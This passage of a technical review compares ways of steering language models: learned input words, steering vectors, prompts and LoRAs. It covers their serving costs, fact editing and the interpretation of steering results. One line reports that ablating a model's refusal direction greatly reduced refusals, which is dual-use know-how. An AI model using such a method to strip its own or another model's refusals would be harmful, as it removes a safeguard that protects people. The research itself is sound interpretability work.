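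Concepts that are easy to steer in one model also tend to be easy to steer in another. Tan and colleagues ranked behaviours by steerability in Llama and Qwen, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Billa found that measurements on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted steering effects in Llama 8B with a correlation of 0.85, so a developer can screen concepts on a smaller model first.

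### Access, storage and serving

The table compares what each method requires in practice for a model the size of Mistral 7B. Storage is calculated at two bytes per number, and the LoRA is the one Park and colleagues trained.

| | Prompt | Learned word | Steering vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to make it | Text | Weights | Activations, or weights if trained | Weights |
| Access needed to use it | Text | Input embeddings | Activations | Weights |
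| Storage per concept | The text | 8 kB | 8 kB per layer | 6.8 MB |
| Tokens added to the input | All of its text | One, plus any sentence around it | None | None |

A library of 1,000 learned words or single-layer vectors would take about 8 MB, compared with 6.8 GB for 1,000 LoRAs. For most companies, access matters more than storage. Customers who can only send text to a model can't use learned words or vectors unless the provider supports them. Supporting learned words is the smaller change, because the provider only has to accept extra rows in the embedding table.

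Providers usually process many users' requests together in a batch. Learned words are easy to batch, since each request looks up different rows of the embedding table and the rest of the computation is the same. Vectors can also be batched, but the server has to keep track of which vector, strength and positions belong to each request. For a batch of 64, it can add a table with 64 rows at the chosen layer, one per request, with zeros for requests that don't use steering. Requests that use different LoRAs can share a batch only if the LoRAs are unmerged, because merging gives each one a different set of model weights. With unmerged LoRAs, the server has to compute a separate correction for each request.

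Servers also save time by storing the keys and values for a system prompt that many users share. A learned word placed after that prompt leaves them valid, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. Adding a steering vector at the prompt's positions makes the stored keys and values wrong for every layer above it, so the server has to recompute them. Steering only the positions after the prompt avoids this.

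When the provider updates the model, the operator only has to test a prompt again. Replacing a difference-in-means vector takes fairly little compute. Braun found that about 150 pairs of examples were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, or about 300 runs of the model with no training, though the operator may have to tune the strength again. A learned word has to be retrained, and a single pass through Park and colleagues' data took 50 minutes.

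If the original examples are still available, making a new vector is therefore usually better than mapping the old one, since the mapped vectors lost between 7% and 70% of the effect in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. Mapping makes more sense when the examples are gone, or when a developer has hundreds of vectors to move, because one map works for all of them.

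## What each method shows about where concepts are represented

A control method's success does not prove that the model represents the concept at the point where the method acts. A learned word can work even if the concept is not represented in the embedding table, and a steering vector can work at layer 15 even if the concept is not represented there. Both kinds of success still reveal something about the model.

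### What a working input vector shows

Training a learned word doesn't change the model's existing weights, so the layers could already produce any behavior the word causes, given the right input. If the word produces flattery on new questions, the layers must already be able to write flattering answers. The embedding only has to trigger that ability and need not contain any information about flattery itself.

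Saying that a frozen model "could already do" something is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a trained input vector can make the model reproduce even random words. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov et al. (2025) trained a separate input vector for each of many texts while keeping the model frozen. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book, getting at least 99% of them right when given the correct preceding tokens, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Fan fiction published after the model's release worked about as well as old books, so the model wasn't just recalling its training data. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) showed that a model can also write out such a text without being given the correct preceding tokens, by picking the most likely token at each step.

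It is implausible that Llama already had a concept of those random words. Generalisation distinguishes a learned concept from a memorised text. Hewitt and colleagues tested their learned words on new questions, so the words can't work by storing answers and must draw on something the model can apply to many topics. If a plain English request has the same effect, that is even better evidence that the model already had the concept, because nobody has optimised the request to produce that effect.

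None of this shows that the embedding table stores the concept. The table had no row for the word before training, and the new row affects the output only through the layers that process it. The same effect can also be produced at more than one place in the model. Under the conditions of Zhu and Zhu's theorem, shifting an existing token's activation gives an attention head the same output as adding a token.

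### What a learned embedding holds

The tower experiment by Sastre and Rosá helps distinguish selecting information already in the model from storing something new. The word learned for the Eiffel Tower gave the model access to facts, while the word for the fictional Austral Tower conveyed only a general theme, and the model produced made-up details. The Austral Tower word still worked in analogies and creative tasks, so its embedding held a usable concept.

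The embedding did not hold the building's height, even though one vector can hold 1,568 tokens. The 35-page invented article probably contains several times more text than one embedding can hold for a model of this type, so training favours information that helps predict many passages, such as the general theme, over a height that appears in only a few. Selecting a familiar tower takes much less information, since 20 bits are enough to pick one item out of a million.

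Sastre and Rosá replaced the Eiffel Tower's name completely with the new word, but in the other article they kept "(Austral Tower)" in plain text after every occurrence of the new word. This name already helped the model predict what followed, so the embedding had less to contribute, which may be another reason for the missing facts.

Another way to examine a learned word's embedding is to ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for single-sentence answers in Gemma-3-4B-IT and asked the model for ten synonyms. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". Hewitt recalls that "lack" at first looked like a negative result, because the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

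When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", however, its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. Gemma's tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt notes that both "lack" and the learned word produce this terse tone, but directly asking for a single sentence doesn't. The embedding had apparently picked up the examples' terse style, which the description "single-sentence" leaves out.

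Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms because they seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. "Lack" closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's default and the training examples. In a later test of the same concept, "statement" closed 86%, "text" 60%, "declaration" 51% and "record" none. The result for "text" suggests that any odd noun in "Give me a … answer" might shorten the reply. Testing randomly chosen nouns would show whether "lack" has more effect than an arbitrary noun.

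Longer descriptions capture more of a learned word's effect than single-word synonyms do. Across the seven simple concepts, the learned words closed 92% of the gap on average, descriptions compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. But a description can score high without meaning the same thing as the word. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself. That description included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, and a judge will rate gibberish as wrong even if it barely resembles the training examples.

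### What a working steering vector shows

If adding a vector at layer 15 produces flattery, the later layers respond to the vector's direction, but the model may not use that direction when it flatters someone without steering. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the score for a flattering answer is h₁ + h₂. On ordinary text, flattery changes only h₁, while h₂ stays at 0. Adding (0, 3) still raises the score as much as adding (3, 0).

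Mishra and colleagues caution against treating successful steering as evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt, because steered activations almost surely match no state that a prompt can produce. A claim that the model enters a similar state without steering also needs separate evidence.

Successful steering at layer 15 also doesn't show that the concept first appears there, because a difference that arises at layer 5 can still be present in the residual stream at layer 15.

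Researchers can test whether the model relies on a direction by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Ablating the refusal direction, for example, greatly reduced refusals, though other components of refusal remained. AxBench found that good detectors can steer badly, so a direction can carry information that later layers don't respond to. Successful detection is evidence that a direction carries information about the concept, successful steering is evidence that later layers respond to it, and successful ablation is evidence that the model relies on it.

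### Changing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Research on editing facts raised this problem before research on learned words did. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding where GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, stores a fact, using 652 facts that the model could already recall correctly.

The first was causal tracing. Researchers add noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations at a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

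tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 54%.

The second was to replace the fact with a false one by changing the weights of one MLP block, using an editing method called ROME. The layers with large tracing effects were not the best ones to edit, as they should have been if editing worked best where the model stored a fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

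Editing succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also predicted little with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override the stored information. Tracing measures where information about the fact passes through the model, which need not be where an edit can change the answer.

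*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with changes to activations, which are closer to steering. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and made the model more truthful by adding vectors to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch added similar vectors to randomly chosen heads, and this worked much less well, which looked like strong evidence that the probe-selected heads represent truthfulness.

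Wang and Veitch then trained the changes with a preference loss. Changes at random heads now often worked as well as changes at the selected heads, and nearly as well as training at every head. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of training at every head, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy.

Each change directly altered only the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer. Information from a head that does represent truthfulness could therefore have controlled a change at another head. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about inferring where a concept is represented from where a trained steering vector works. A difference in means can work only if the two kinds of activation differ at the chosen place, but training can find an effective change in a place with no special connection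 to the concept.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The vector itself may not be unique, even at a fixed layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation that holds for small changes:

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The matrix J describes how each entry of the activation affects each output score. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector v does not change the approximate result, so v and v + v₀ are equally good. Suppose there is one output score and J = (2, 0), so that only the first entry matters. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) both raise the score by 2, though they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92).

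The argument is less general than it looks because J depends on the prompt. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, their difference must be a direction that J maps to zero on every prompt. Such a direction need not exist, since a language model has far more output scores than activation entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that J's effective rank is low, which means many directions have very little effect rather than exactly none.

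One test of the claim that steering vectors aren't unique used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But if the original vector was much longer than 1, this addition barely changed its direction. The test shows that steering tolerates small random errors, which is less surprising than the original claim.

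Another test compared the difference in means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This result is convincing only if both vectors clearly changed the trait. Two vectors with almost no effect would also give similar scores, and that may be the simplest explanation when the vectors point in partly opposite directions.

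The hidden-city experiment described earlier gives better evidence, because different training runs produced quite different vectors. Learned words can vary too. Africa and Holmes trained three inoculation words per model for sports and three for finance. After fine-tuning with the two extra words, average danger without the label was within 0.017 of the result for the original word. So a vector or embedding that works isn't necessarily *the* model's representation of the concept.

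### Recognising a concept without producing it

A model may respond differently to a learned word when it has to write an example of the concept and when it has to identify one. Africa and Holmes examined this in a pilot study of 96 training runs, using Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters and three concepts. Each word had to pass two tests on new pairs of answers:

- recognition: an AUC of at least 0.80 for telling answers with the trait from answers without it, where guessing gives 0.50
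- consistency: choosing the same answer as the one with more of the trait, whichever came first, in at least 60% of pairs

Words trained on questions about the concept passed for every model and concept, except in one run, which narrowly missed the second threshold. Words trained only on requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases.

So a word trained only to trigger a behaviour usually doesn't help the model identify it. However, the pilot tested the words only as names for the behaviour, not as triggers, so some may have failed at both. Hewitt and colleagues' request-trained words worked well, so this probably doesn't explain all 11 failures, but their study used a different model and mostly different concepts.

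A learned word can also do well on recognition and comparison but have a much weaker effect than an English label when used as a system prompt. In the main experiments, nearly all of Africa and Holmes' words scored at least 93% on recognition and comparison. But using one of the sports or finance words as the frozen Qwen model's system prompt multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by only about two to five. English labels multiplied the same odds by 55 to more than a million across the models and tasks tested. Part of the word's weakness may come from using it alone in the system prompt, since its training requests had put it inside a sentence.

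The models' own descriptions were no more reliable. When asked what the sports word meant, Qwen most often answered "imbalance" and occasionally gave answers such as "risky" and "careless". Gemma's most common answer was "understand", and OLMo's was "entity". Inoculation with the word still protected all three models against the typed English label. A learned word can therefore be useful even if the model can't explain it, and a good explanation wouldn't show that the word can trigger the behaviour.

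### Training a word to stand for a vector

A researcher can also train a new word on answers the model generates while steered with a vector, then ask the model what the word means. In an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, researchers did this with each of three difference-in-means vectors, for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

The model described the "evil" word mainly as existential dread, with evil as a minor part. It described the sycophancy word as warmth and the hallucination word as mysticism. When the researchers instead trained a word on answers from a model prompted to be evil, the description was much closer to the ordinary meaning of evil.

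The next test is more informative, since such descriptions can be unreliable. The researchers prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil, then had the unmodified model process the answers. Its activations were about as far along the "evil" vector as they were for the steered answers, but a judge gave the dreadful answers an average evil score of 19 out of 100, compared with 93 for the steered ones. Dreadful text therefore moves the activations along this vector even when the text is not very evil.

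The vector doesn't capture only dread, since answers that were evil but not dreadful also pointed strongly along it, though slightly less so. The original examples may have mixed evil and dread, because a model asked to act evil may write like a melodramatic villain. A similar test for sycophancy gave a smaller difference, with the score falling from 89 to 55 when the answers were warm but not sycophantic.

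The word is trained on text written under steering, which also reflects the questions, the model's usual style and any damage from steering, so it is not a translation of the vector either. Training never compares the activations that the word and the vector produce. The method is useful for finding possible side meanings of a vector, but each one needs a separate test, and this experiment covered only one fairly small model.

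### Where the inoculation word separates from ordinary text

Africa and Holmes also measured where in the network their learned word has a distinctive effect. They compared the word with about 1,040 system prompts that a user could type, most of them random single tokens. For each one, they recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt and averaged it over the middle third of the layers. They then calculated:

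isolation = distance from the word's state to the nearest typed state ÷ median distance between a typed state and its nearest neighbour

If typed states are usually 2 units from their nearest neighbour and the word's state is 16 units from the nearest typed state, its isolation is 16/2 = 8. The table gives results for extreme sports from one fine-tuning run per model.

| Isolation | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
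|---|---|---|---|
| Learned word, frozen model | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Learned word, after fine-tuning | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Untrained copy of "thing", after fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Typed prompts, 95th percentile | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

On Gemma and OLMo, the word's state is separate only after fine-tuning. On Qwen, it is already separate in the frozen model, and fine-tuning more than doubles the distance. In repeat measurements with other sports runs and with finance, isolation scores after fine-tuning ranged from 2.7 to 24.1, always above the range for typed prompts.

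The trained words are much less separated in the embedding table. On OLMo, the trained embeddings stayed close to "thing", with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80, and were closer to their nearest neighbour in the vocabulary than at least 94% of sampled tokens were to theirs. But OLMo's word was the most isolated of the three in the middle layers. A randomly embedded token was further from the vocabulary than any trained word, but its state stayed near those of typed prompts. An unusual embedding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an unusual state in later layers.

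Africa and Holmes measured 12 layers separately and found no separation at the first. Separation emerged between 15% and 40% of the way through the network and peaked in the middle. On Gemma, it shrank again near the output. It started late partly because they measured at the final prompt position, which contains the same token regardless of the system prompt. The learned word can affect that position only after attention has carried information there.

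The peak also doesn't show where the model stores or produces the unwanted trait. For sycophancy, the word's state was clearly separate on both models tested, but Qwen still accepted many wrong answers without the word. For harassment, the state was separate on OLMo but not on Qwen or Gemma. Africa and Holmes interpret separation as necessary for blocking typed prompts but not sufficient to prevent the trait from appearing without the word. To test which layers carry the word's effect, they could copy activations from a run with the word into a run without it, one layer at a time, and see which layers bring back the reckless advice.
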